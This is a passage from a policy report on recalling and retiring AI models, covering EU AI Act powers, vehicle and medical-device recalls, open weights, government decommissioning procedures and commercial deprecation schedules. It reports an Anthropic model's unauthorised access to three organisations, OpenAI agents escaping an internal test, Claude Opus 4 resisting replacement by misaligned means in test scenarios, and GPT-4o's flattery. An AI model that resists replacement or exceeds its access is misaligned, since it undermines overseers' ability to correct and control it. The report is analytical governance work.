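The Commission has threatened a recall but is not publicly known to have requested one. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in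 extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

In October, the Commission confirmed that it had questioned providers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. By early December, no request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model had become public.

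Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Even if the Act applies, a recall is a poor remedy for a model that no customer has received, so the Commission would need to require better containment inside the company.

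### Recalls of cars and medical devices

Under American law, owners often keep a recalled product. Car makers must remedy a safety defect free of charge, and a repair counts as a recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States, because its Autopilot system did too little to make drivers pay attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been investigating crashes involving Autopilot for more than two years. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers.

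Tesla's Autopilot recall did not require owners to visit a garage, and Autopilot remained available. Under the EU's definitions, this would have been a correction, not a recall, because Tesla neither took the system back nor disabled it. A reported "recall" of AI software therefore may not mean that anyone stopped using it.

An update over the internet can reach almost every car, whereas many owners never respond to an ordinary recall notice, but the update may not solve the problem. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot recall after crashes involving cars that had received the update. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026, according to TechCrunch. This was a withdrawal in the EU's sense, since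 cars already on the road kept the system.

Waymo's recall in December 2025 shows the same weakness. The robotaxi company recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had already installed an update in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, continued to report violations. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. A recall notice and a completed update therefore don't prove that the changed software is safe.

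Regulators can act faster when a company needs a permit to operate. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for service to the public, effective immediately. It said the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

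California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, while the Tesla recall came more than two years after the investigation began. California could halt one company's fleet by suspending two permits, but NHTSA was dealing with two million privately owned cars whose drivers were supposed to stay in control. Cruise paused its driverless service in the rest of the country two days after the suspension, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

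The suspension had no end date, and Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service. Correcting the software did not restore the trust Cruise had lost by concealing part of what happened in the crash. In November 2024, the company admitted to filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement (109 recalls) and delay or loss of function (44).

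The early recalls support the argument for close monitoring in a device's first year. Many AI devices reach the market through a process that compares them with an existing device and often requires no trial on patients. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, though this does not prove that missing trials caused the faults.

Many of the devices were new, which raises the 43% share of early recalls because there had been little time for late ones. One device can also have several recalls, and some of the recalls involved physical or chemical hazards rather than the AI. On the other hand, a slow loss of accuracy may never lead to a recall because no one notices it. Like Tesla's recalls, an FDA recall can be a correction that leaves the device in use.

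### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every user within hours because the model ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power, since anyone can copy the file, rename it and run the model offline.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2, then removed it within a day because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again elsewhere, so Microsoft could withdraw its own copy but could not recall the others. 404 Media described the outcome in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test, But Now It's Everywhere*.

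The EU AI Act's definition of recall fits published models badly. It covers systems held by deployers, and the Act does not count people who use AI privately as deployers. If the Commission asked a developer to recall a published model, the developer could warn users and ask them to delete their copies, but could not make them comply.

Some measures would still reduce its use:

- Hosting sites can remove the file and block new uploads of it. This makes the model harder to find, although people can alter a copy so that a filter no longer recognises it, or share it directly.
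- Cloud companies can stop offering the model as a service. The largest models need expensive servers, so many customers use them this way. A well-funded attacker can still rent or buy the hardware.
- Authorities can act against products built on the model. The maker of a triage tool that uses downloaded weights is the provider of that tool, so the authority can order it to recall the tool from hospitals.
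- The developer can publish a safer version and explain the fault in the old one. Careful users will switch, but somebody who wants the dangerous ability will not.

These measures work best on people who would probably have obeyed a recall anyway. They help much more when the problem is a mistake, such as bad medical advice, than when the system can help someone build a weapon.

The law partly adapts to this loss of control. Teichmann explains that the AI Act relaxes some duties for providers who release their weights, because they no longer control how others use the model, and shifts the burden towards those who deploy it. The Omnibus takes a similar approach to tools that make sexual images without consent. When users get around the safeguards, a provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for its method of release, including open-source release.

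This seems fair to a developer who can't carry out a recall, but it could also reward companies for giving up control. A company that publishes its model's weights has chosen to make a recall impossible, so it makes sense to ask more of it before release, when it can still decide not to publish. The Act does some of this, since its exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk.

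In July 2025, OpenAI delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish, and chief executive Sam Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Before releasing the model as gpt-oss in August, the company trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. Such a test substitutes for some of the evidence that a provider of an online model could gather after release.

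Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Filters and trained refusals are weak protection for published weights, because users can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data. The resulting models performed about as well on other subjects, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about the missing topics. They could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt, so an attacker with a library or search tool could get around some of the protection.

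Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal had an effect, but the published model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Hacking skill may be harder to remove than knowledge of biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one, and removing that skill would make it worse at the work customers pay for.

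Moonshot published the weights on November 4, twelve days after the release. Until then, it could have withdrawn the model from all users if testers had found a capability that was too dangerous.

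## Planned retirement and its procedures

Most AI systems slowly become less useful, or lose the people who understood them, without ever becoming dangerous enough for anyone to recall them. They keep running because nobody has to decide whether to retire them. Retiring such a system can take months, and most of the work involves things other than the model.

### Reasons to end a system that still runs

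Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 housing benefit claims a month. A model gives each claim a risk score, and caseworkers check the 500 highest-scoring claims for overpayments. Caseworkers can keep seeing these scores long after the agency should have retired the system.

A model that learned from claims made in 2019 may no longer fit claimants if they now pay higher rents and work less regular hours. Engineers call this drift, and retraining can correct it if the agency has enough recent cases with known outcomes. The system may also no longer serve a purpose, for instance because parliament abolished the rule that the checks enforced. Or the supplier may have closed, so that nobody repairs new security holes.

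The system may also cost more than it is worth. Suppose it costs €30,000 a month to run, and the 500 checks uncover 60 overpayments a month, worth €1,200 each on average. In a trial, checking 500 claims at random uncovers 40 overpayments. The score therefore adds only 20, worth €24,000, and the system loses €6,000 a month. The agency needs the random sample to detect this loss, because the 60 overpayments together are worth €72,000, well above the running cost.

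Finally, the official who ordered the system may have left the post without a successor. This is probably the worst of these situations, because nobody is then checking for the others.

Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), gives similar reasons for retiring a bank's model in its *Guideline E-23* (2025), and adds "excessive overrides", meaning that staff keep rejecting the model's output. The guidance on NIST's MANAGE 2.4, as myctrl.tools reproduces it, includes repairs that are beyond the organisation's capacity. A small agency may therefore have good reason to give up a system that a large ministry could fix.

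### The Australian government's seven criteria

Australia has a retirement procedure for its government agencies. Dundas Lawyers counts 42 statements and 148 criteria in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025). Statements 40 to 42 cover planning the retirement, shutting the system down and completing the documentation. They contain seven criteria, all mandatory:

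| Criterion | What the agency must do | What the notes add |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | Define the scope of the work | State which components it will shut down, disable or reuse, and why |
| 143 | Analyse the impact | Identify dependencies, risks and alternatives that would keep the service going |
| 144 | Communicate the retirement in advance | Give staff, partners and users the schedule, the reasons and help with alternatives, and consider a review of the system's whole life |
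| 145 | Keep compliance records | Include records from the retirement itself |
| 146 | Disable the computing resources dedicated to the system | Nothing |
| 147 | Securely decommission or repurpose those resources, including shared components | Wipe servers and storage, reconfigure reused parts and end cloud services |
| 148 | Finalise the documentation | Record decisions and lessons, and send stakeholders a final report |

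"Mandatory" has a limited meaning here. According to the online introduction to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI technical standard*, an agency must satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard, and the notes are guidance unless otherwise specified. Agencies that adopt the standard are accountable for meeting it, but GovTech Review's *DTA releases new AI technical standard* reports that the government only "encouraged" agencies to start applying it. For pilots, the whole standard is guidance, even though a pilot can affect real people, as Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check did.

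An agency that wipes its servers under criterion 147 before copying the records it needs under criterion 145 cannot recover those records. The danger is greater with AI agents, because the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* extends criterion 147 to each agent's processes, memory, tools and logs.

The seven criteria describe how to end a system but set no level of drift or cost at which an agency has to end it. They also include no explicit post-shutdown check that other software has stopped using the system.

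### NIST and the rules for bank models

NIST covers both the decision to retire a system and the procedure for doing so, though in less detail. Under GOVERN 1.7, it suggests a standing retirement policy for all of an organisation's systems, covering users' and communities' concerns, linked systems, legal requirements and the move to a replacement. For individual systems, MANAGE 2.4 recommends setting shutdown thresholds in advance and having a backup ready.

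NIST suggests keeping whatever is needed to understand or run the retired system later, such as usernames and passwords. If those passwords still open live databases, the archive is a security risk. The organisation should revoke them and give any archived copy of the system new ones that work only in an isolated test environment.

Banks have long relied on statistical models, so their regulators have experience with old ones. Under *Guideline E-23*, OSFI expects a bank to take four steps when it retires a model: notify everyone concerned, keep the model and its documentation for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, work out what else a third party's model requires, and monitor the effects on other systems. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions in Canada from May 1, 2027. OSFI gave institutions about 20 months to prepare, although they had asked for three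 years, according to the letter accompanying the guideline.

American regulators, by contrast, included no retirement stage when they replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions adjusting or redeveloping a model that no longer performs as expected, but not retiring it. The inventory it describes covers models "under development or in use", so a bank could remove a model from its inventory the day it stops using it.

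| | When to retire | What to keep | What to check afterwards | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian standard | Not specified | Compliance records | Implications for operations, in the final report | Mandatory for agencies that adopt it |
| NIST | Five situations, under MANAGE 2.4 | The system and related material, for a period the organisation sets | Effects on people and communities | Voluntary |
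| OSFI | Poor performance, changed needs, obsolete data or methods, cost | The model and its documentation, for a set period | Effects on other systems | A regulator's expectation, from May 2027 |
| US bank guidance | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not enforceable |

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from its guidance. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, on which regulators planned to request information. A bank retiring a chatbot or an agent therefore gets less help from its regulator than one retiring an older kind of system.

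### Retiring a benefits agency's risk score

The benefits agency decides to end its risk score and choose claims at random instead. Its plan might look like this:

| Weeks | Step | The step is complete when |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | First review | The director has decided to end the score and put one official in charge |
| 3–6 | Inventory of dependent systems | The official has a list of everything that feeds the model or uses its scores |
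| 7–8 | Impact analysis | Every item on the list has a replacement, or a reason not to need one |
| 9–12 | Replacement | Caseworkers can draw a random sample and check it by hand |
| 13–16 | Notice | Staff, the supplier and claimants' groups have had a chance to object |
| 17–20 | Parallel running | The random checks have met a target set beforehand |
| 21 | Shutdown | The model no longer produces scores |
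| 22 | Revocation of accounts and keys | No login or password that belonged to the system still works |
| 23–36 | Watch for remaining calls | Fourteen weeks have passed without one |
| 37 | Final sign-off | An official from outside the team has seen the evidence |

**Inventory.** The documentation mentions only one use of the model, the caseworkers' screen, so the engineers read the last 100 days of access logs. They find that the debt collection team downloads the scores every quarter to decide whom to call first. Logs that short can miss a task that runs once a year, so the engineers also search the agency's software for the model's address and find that the annual budget forecast uses the model too. Finally, they list the model's data sources, such as a nightly copy of tax data. If that copy continued after the model was retired, the agency would be collecting personal data for no purpose.

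**Impact analysis.** The debt team used the score to choose whom to call, but nobody ever tested it for that purpose, so the team switches to the size and age of each debt. The 230 people under investigation because of a high score are a harder problem. The agency has a caseworker review each file and close those with no other ground for suspicion.

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* points out that early notice of a retirement gives anyone who relies on the system without the team's knowledge a chance to speak up. The agency waits to announce the date until it can describe a replacement, but does so while the plan can still change.

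**Parallel running.** For four weeks, caseworkers check random claims while the model keeps scoring in the background. They must not see the scores, which could influence how closely they check. The agency expects about 40 overpayments from 500 random claims, though chance will usually put the number anywhere between 28 and 52. It decides in advance to investigate any result below 28 before going on. An agency that is ending a score because it harmed people should suspend the score first and skip this step.

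**Shutdown.** The engineers switch the model off for one day, see what breaks, and then switch it off for good. The main danger is software that fails silently. If the budget forecast receives no score and fills in a zero, it will predict no fraud. The old address should return a message saying that the score no longer exists.

**Revocation.** The model has an account that can read tax records, and the supplier has a remote login. The model also shares a password with the program that prints letters, so the engineers give that program its own password before they cancel the shared one. NHIMG, a trade group that focuses on the accounts software uses, warns that shared passwords and inherited permissions can keep "mostly retired" systems running.

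As a last check, a small program stays at the model's old address for fourteen weeks and records any attempt to use it. This is slightly longer than a quarter, so the program should catch a quarterly task. Any call comes from something the inventory missed, and the fourteen weeks start again once the engineers have dealt with it. Before signing, the outside official sees this log, the list of cancelled accounts, the supplier's confirmation that its access has ended, and proof that the records the agency must keep are in its archive.

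If this work takes €90,000 of staff time, the agency needs 15 months to recover the cost from the €6,000 a month it saves by retiring the score. A manager with an annual budget would therefore spend less that year by keeping the score in use.

### Retirements in practice

The best count of retirements comes from the US federal government's annual inventory of its AI uses. The 2025 edition had 3,611 entries (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026), of which about 9%, or roughly 325, were retired (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

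The 9% understates how often agencies end a use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a retired use as one that was in the previous year's inventory and has since ended, so retired uses should be compared with the 2024 inventory, which was much shorter. If agencies followed the definition, they ended between 15% and 19% of the uses in that inventory, depending on which published total for 2024 one takes.

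That is a fairly high rate, but the definition also includes projects that agencies abandoned during development. The inventory records when a use began, but not when or why it ended, and an agency has to list a retired use only once. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some agencies also leave out the identifying numbers that would let outsiders follow a system from year to year. So the inventory shows that agencies end AI projects, but not whether they do so in an orderly way.

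Two cases suggest that public bodies often end a system because of outside pressure rather than a planned review. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, began using a model in 2013 to choose which benefit applicants to investigate. A public inspectorate found in 2018 that the model's design did not ensure equal treatment, and a former data protection officer at the agency warned in 2020 that the model broke EU privacy law, Computer Weekly reported. The agency rejected the inspectorate's analysis.

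Journalists later found that the model wrongly singled out women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes, among others. Amnesty International called for an end to its use in November 2024. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation in June 2025. According to Computer Weekly, the agency that ran the model stopped using it during the investigation. IMY then closed the case without an order (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The model had run for about twelve years, seven of them after the first official criticism.

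A chatbot that advised businesses in New York City shut down shortly after an audit. The city comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The office that ran it disagreed with every recommendation and made no changes, according to a summary by the New York City Comptroller (2025).

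The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, then decided to end the chatbot and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) notes that this is close to the reported cost of building it and that its running cost was unclear. Wrong answers are a reason to end a system, but the money already spent on it is not. When The Markup reported the decision on January 30, 2026, the city had no date for taking the chatbot down.

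### What keeps old systems running

An organisation that retires its own AI system has to set the date itself and can always postpone it, whereas a supplier that withdraws a product sets a date that forces its customers to act. According to tianpan.co's *The AI Feature Sunset Playbook Nobody Writes* (2026), an engineer's account of retiring features built on language models, switching off the model's endpoint is easy. Dealing with what has grown up around it, such as prompts, test cases and the team's knowledge of past failures, takes three months and doesn't get anyone promoted.

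The US government faces further difficulties, which Brookings describes as obstacles to adopting AI but which also make AI systems harder to retire. Agencies have lost technical staff since early 2025, and a departing engineer may be the only person who knows which programs use a system's scores. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details. A contractor may understand a system it built better than the agency does, and the contractor loses income when the system is retired. Agencies also start planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so an official who finds that a system is useless will probably have no money set aside to remove it.

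An agency can solve part of this by contract if it negotiates the terms before it depends on the supplier. Rhonda Farrell, a consultant writing on GovLoop, recommends exit clauses that require the supplier to export the agency's data, support the service during the changeover and place the model in escrow. In escrow, a third party holds a copy of the model and releases it under agreed conditions, for example if the supplier closes.

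An escrow copy helps only an agency that has the staff and computers to run it, and a company that sells one large model to thousands of customers is unlikely to provide one. For such models, the agency should ask for long notice instead. A fixed price for the supplier's help with the retirement may be more useful than either, because the agency could set the money aside when it buys the system and the supplier could not raise the price when the agency wants to leave.

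### Should permission to use a system expire?

OSFI expects banks to record the next review date for each model that carries significant risk, but its guideline does not require a bank that misses the date to stop using the model. Under a stricter rule, permission to use a system would expire unless a named official renewed it. Permission would then lapse for any system that nobody is responsible for, since nobody would renew it. The rule would also put the burden of proof on those who want to keep using a system.

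The case against automatic expiry is strong, because a missed form can shut down a system that people may need. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses that US agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Ending them all would have removed tools that support medical care for veterans, without evidence that any particular tool was unsafe. Officials who know that expiry can have such effects will renew almost every system.

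They may also avoid the rule by relabelling a system, as some federal agencies may have done before the April 2026 deadline. A fixed date also has no connection with when a system goes wrong. Managers could treat a valid permit as proof that a system is sound and put off dealing with a fault until the next renewal.

If each renewal took three working days, an agency with 300 AI uses would spend 900 working days a year on renewals, or about four full-time jobs. Limiting the rule to high-impact uses, which made up about 12% of the federal inventory, would reduce that to 108 days.

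If permission for the Swedish model had expired every three years, the agency would have had to decide whether to renew it in 2019, a year after the inspectorate's criticism, and again in 2022. The agency had rejected that criticism, so it would presumably have renewed it both times. An expiry date would have helped only if somebody outside the agency had made the decision, or if the agency had been required to publish its reasons.

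Expiry makes most sense for a system that selects people for investigation, because random selection can replace it the next morning. For an emergency triage tool, a missed review should trigger an alert to the hospital's board and, after a short grace period, a block on new uses of the tool. Nurses should keep the scores they rely on until the hospital has tested a replacement.

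## Retiring a model that many people use

When an AI company retires a model, everyone who uses it has to be ready by the date the company sets. Some have built products on the model, some are studying it, and some talk to it every day. By contrast, a benefits agency that retires its own risk score can postpone the shutdown until every program that used the score has a replacement.

### How a commercial retirement works

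Most business customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. Each request specifies a model. To retire a model, the provider first announces that it is "deprecated", meaning that it still works but the provider advises against using it and plans to end it. The announcement usually recommends a replacement. During the notice period, customers test the replacement and rewrite whatever depends on the old model. From the final day, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests for the old model return an error, so any product that still names it stops working.

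A customer can easily miss the announcement. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, but warns those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. Amazon sets its own schedule for Bedrock, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages, so the same model can be retired on different days for different customers. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable format, so customers can automate the check.

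Google recently ended access to two models in another way, by automatically redirecting requests to newer ones. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) reports that on November 2 Google gave developers 29 days' notice. From December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the newer models' prices. Requests with settings that the new models do not accept may fail, and customers whose requests succeed get answers from a model they did not choose.

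Firerun describes sending a retired model's requests to another model as worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown causes an error that is obvious on the first day. That seems right for a hospital's triage tool, where the other model's scores could be wrong but look normal for weeks. For a recipe app, a slightly different answer is probably better than none.

### Notice periods in policy and in practice

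The three largest American developers promise different things:

| Company | Published policy | Recent case | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants and image models, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5, ending December 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| OpenAI | As above | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, ending January 14, 2027 | 3 months |
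| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended November 30, 2026 | 61 days |
| Google | A retirement date for most stable models, often a year after release | Gemini 2.5 Pro, rerouted from December 1, 2026 | 29 days for the switch, after earlier end dates had passed |

OpenAI promises the most notice, but the notice for GPT-4.1 is shorter than its general rule requires. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but no reason is listed for GPT-4.1. The model also does not appear to be one of the specialised variants, such as the coding and deep research models, for which OpenAI promises only three months.

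Anthropic's notice periods have become shorter. It gave developers six months' notice for Claude 2 in January 2025 and for Claude Opus 3 that June. Since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement with a fixed date. Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each current model. For Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, this date is June 9, 2027, so a customer can plan on about a year of use, though Anthropic calls the dates tentative.

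Google sets retirement dates early and then postpones them. In March 2026, Google Cloud listed June 17, 2026, as the last day for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, exactly a year after their release. In April, it moved the date to October 16. In September, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, it postponed the end of an image model from October 2, 2026, to March 2027, with only 18 days left. An extension helps customers who are late, but those who hurried to meet the first date have already spent money doing so. They may also take the next date less seriously.

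Google promises at least two weeks' notice before retiring a preview model, according to a forum reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*. OpenAI advises businesses not to depend on preview models unless they can switch quickly.

Even with generous notice, customers have to switch models often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for 14 months. A hospital that tested it for three months before using it would have had 11 months of service and spent the last two preparing to replace it.

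### GPT-4o's two retirements

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who valued the older model's tone protested. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and chief executive Sam Altman promised ample notice before any future retirement (Nairametrics, *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off GPT-4o, and that they preferred its warmth.

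The second retirement took more than a year, because OpenAI treated different groups of customers differently:

- On November 18, 2025, it told developers that it would remove one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.
- On January 29, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13.
- Business and education customers could use it until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are chatbots set up for a particular task.
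- On October 14, it announced the end of the remaining API versions for January 14, 2027.

Individual subscribers thus got only 15 days. Developers who used the remaining API versions had the model for another eleven months.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for retiring GPT-4o. The first was that its newer models had improved in personality and creative work and let users adjust qualities such as warmth. The second was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI added that retiring old models lets it focus on the ones most people use.

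Fortune (2026) estimated that the 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o could be about 100,000 people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people with access, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

Some of these users described something close to a relationship. One wrote on X that other models say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it", Fortune reported. These users found GPT-5.2 colder, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that detect possible health concerns and discourage such relationships. A replacement that fully satisfied them would have had to drop those guardrails. Posts like this one come from the most upset users, so they cannot show how many of the 100,000 felt the same way or how they fared after February.

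Some people thought users' attachment to GPT-4o was a reason to retire it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes the argument of one critic, Terre, that the model's training made it prone to flattery, mirroring emotions and reinforcing delusions. On this view, the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem. OpenAI had already rolled back an especially flattering update in April 2025.

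The argument has some force, but it could be used to dismiss any protest, since people also defend products that are good for them. OpenAI's January announcement did not give danger as a reason. If OpenAI had thought the model too dangerous to offer, it should not have kept it available for two weeks, let alone for eleven more months in the API.

### Anthropic's commitments to retired models

Anthropic has tried to reduce what people lose when it retires a model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from that date on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the transcripts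 with the weights. Anthropic does not promise to act on those preferences.

Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers still have things to learn from old ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when faced with replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no ethical option, it behaved in misaligned ways. Retiring models in a way they find less threatening might make this less likely. This reason applies even if models have no feelings, because a system that acts to avoid being replaced is still a problem.

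The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The company says it is uncertain about this, but argues that some precautions require few resources, so they are worth taking even if the chance that they matter is small.

In a first trial, Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 about its retirement. The model's answers were mostly neutral, but they included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote an interview protocol and published a support page.

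Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its full retirement process. It retired the model on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model in the Claude app, and others can apply for access through the API. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to post an essay by the model every week for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them.

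Opus 3 may remain an exception. Anthropic chose it partly because users and researchers liked it so much, and has not promised to treat other models the same way. By December 2026 the company had retired seven more models from its API, though it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

Sceptics doubt that any of this is for the models' benefit. Critics cited by The Decoder say it is becoming harder to tell philosophical caution from a marketing spectacle, and a newsletter by a retired chatbot does attract attention. Language models learn how to talk about endings from human writing and from their developers' training, so a moving answer in a retirement interview is weak evidence that a model wants anything. Anthropic concedes that the context of an interview and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

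Fiora Starlight's essay *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026) criticises Anthropic and argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement. Starlight wrote it for the research group Anima Labs, which had not reviewed it. Newer models are much less averse, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that damage them. Better training could also explain this change. If both aversion and its absence count as signs of harm, interviews with models cannot settle whether retirement harms them.

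The promise to keep the weights stands up best to these doubts. Storage is cheap, and saved weights are useful to researchers and investigators even if models have no interests. But no outsider can enforce the promise, and archived weights help nobody until the company lets someone run them.

### Who can object to a retirement

Users can argue that a provider that encourages people to rely on a model should not remove it overnight. A novelist in the middle of a book and a lonely person who talks to the model every evening both depend on it. OpenAI moved old conversations to newer models, so people kept the record but lost the model that had written it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users' reliance supports a claim to time and help in adjusting more strongly than a claim to permanent access, especially when the reliance may be doing harm.

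Researchers need old models to check earlier results. For example, Perez had versions of Claude and Codex classify about 1,400 incidents. Once their makers retire those versions, nobody else can repeat the exercise exactly. A newer model may give different answers, and readers could not tell whether the first result was wrong or the models had changed. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. As it retires older models, outsiders also find it harder to test its claim that biased reasoning has decreased from one model to the next.

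When a developer retires a model, business customers who use it must retest their systems with another. tianpan.co's *The model deprecation cliff* (2026) lists the work involved: checking every prompt, recalculating baseline results, and fixing other software that expects answers in the old format. It adds that computing costs can temporarily rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but gives no data for this.

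The replacement may also do the job worse. In July 2026, a customer wrote in *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on the customer's own tests even after staff had adjusted the prompts. A second customer reported that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the closest match to 2.5 Flash in speed and performance, still fell far short of it. A model can score higher on public benchmarks and still fail at one company's task, though two posts do not show that the newer models are worse in general.

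Some customers also lose models they have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples, because OpenAI shuts these down together with the models they are based on. A company with a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 will lose it on January 14, 2027. It cannot train a replacement through OpenAI's self-service platform after January 6, when OpenAI stops accepting new training jobs there.

The notice period limits how well a customer can test the replacement model. Suppose a hospital needs 30 days to rewrite its triage tool's prompts and then tests the new model on 10 patients a day. With 60 days' notice, it can test the model on 300 patients, about enough to find a fault that affects one in 100. With 180 days' notice, it can test the model on 1,500 patients, about enough to find a fault that affects one in 500. Running the new model on old cases would help, but it would not show how nurses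 respond to the new scores.

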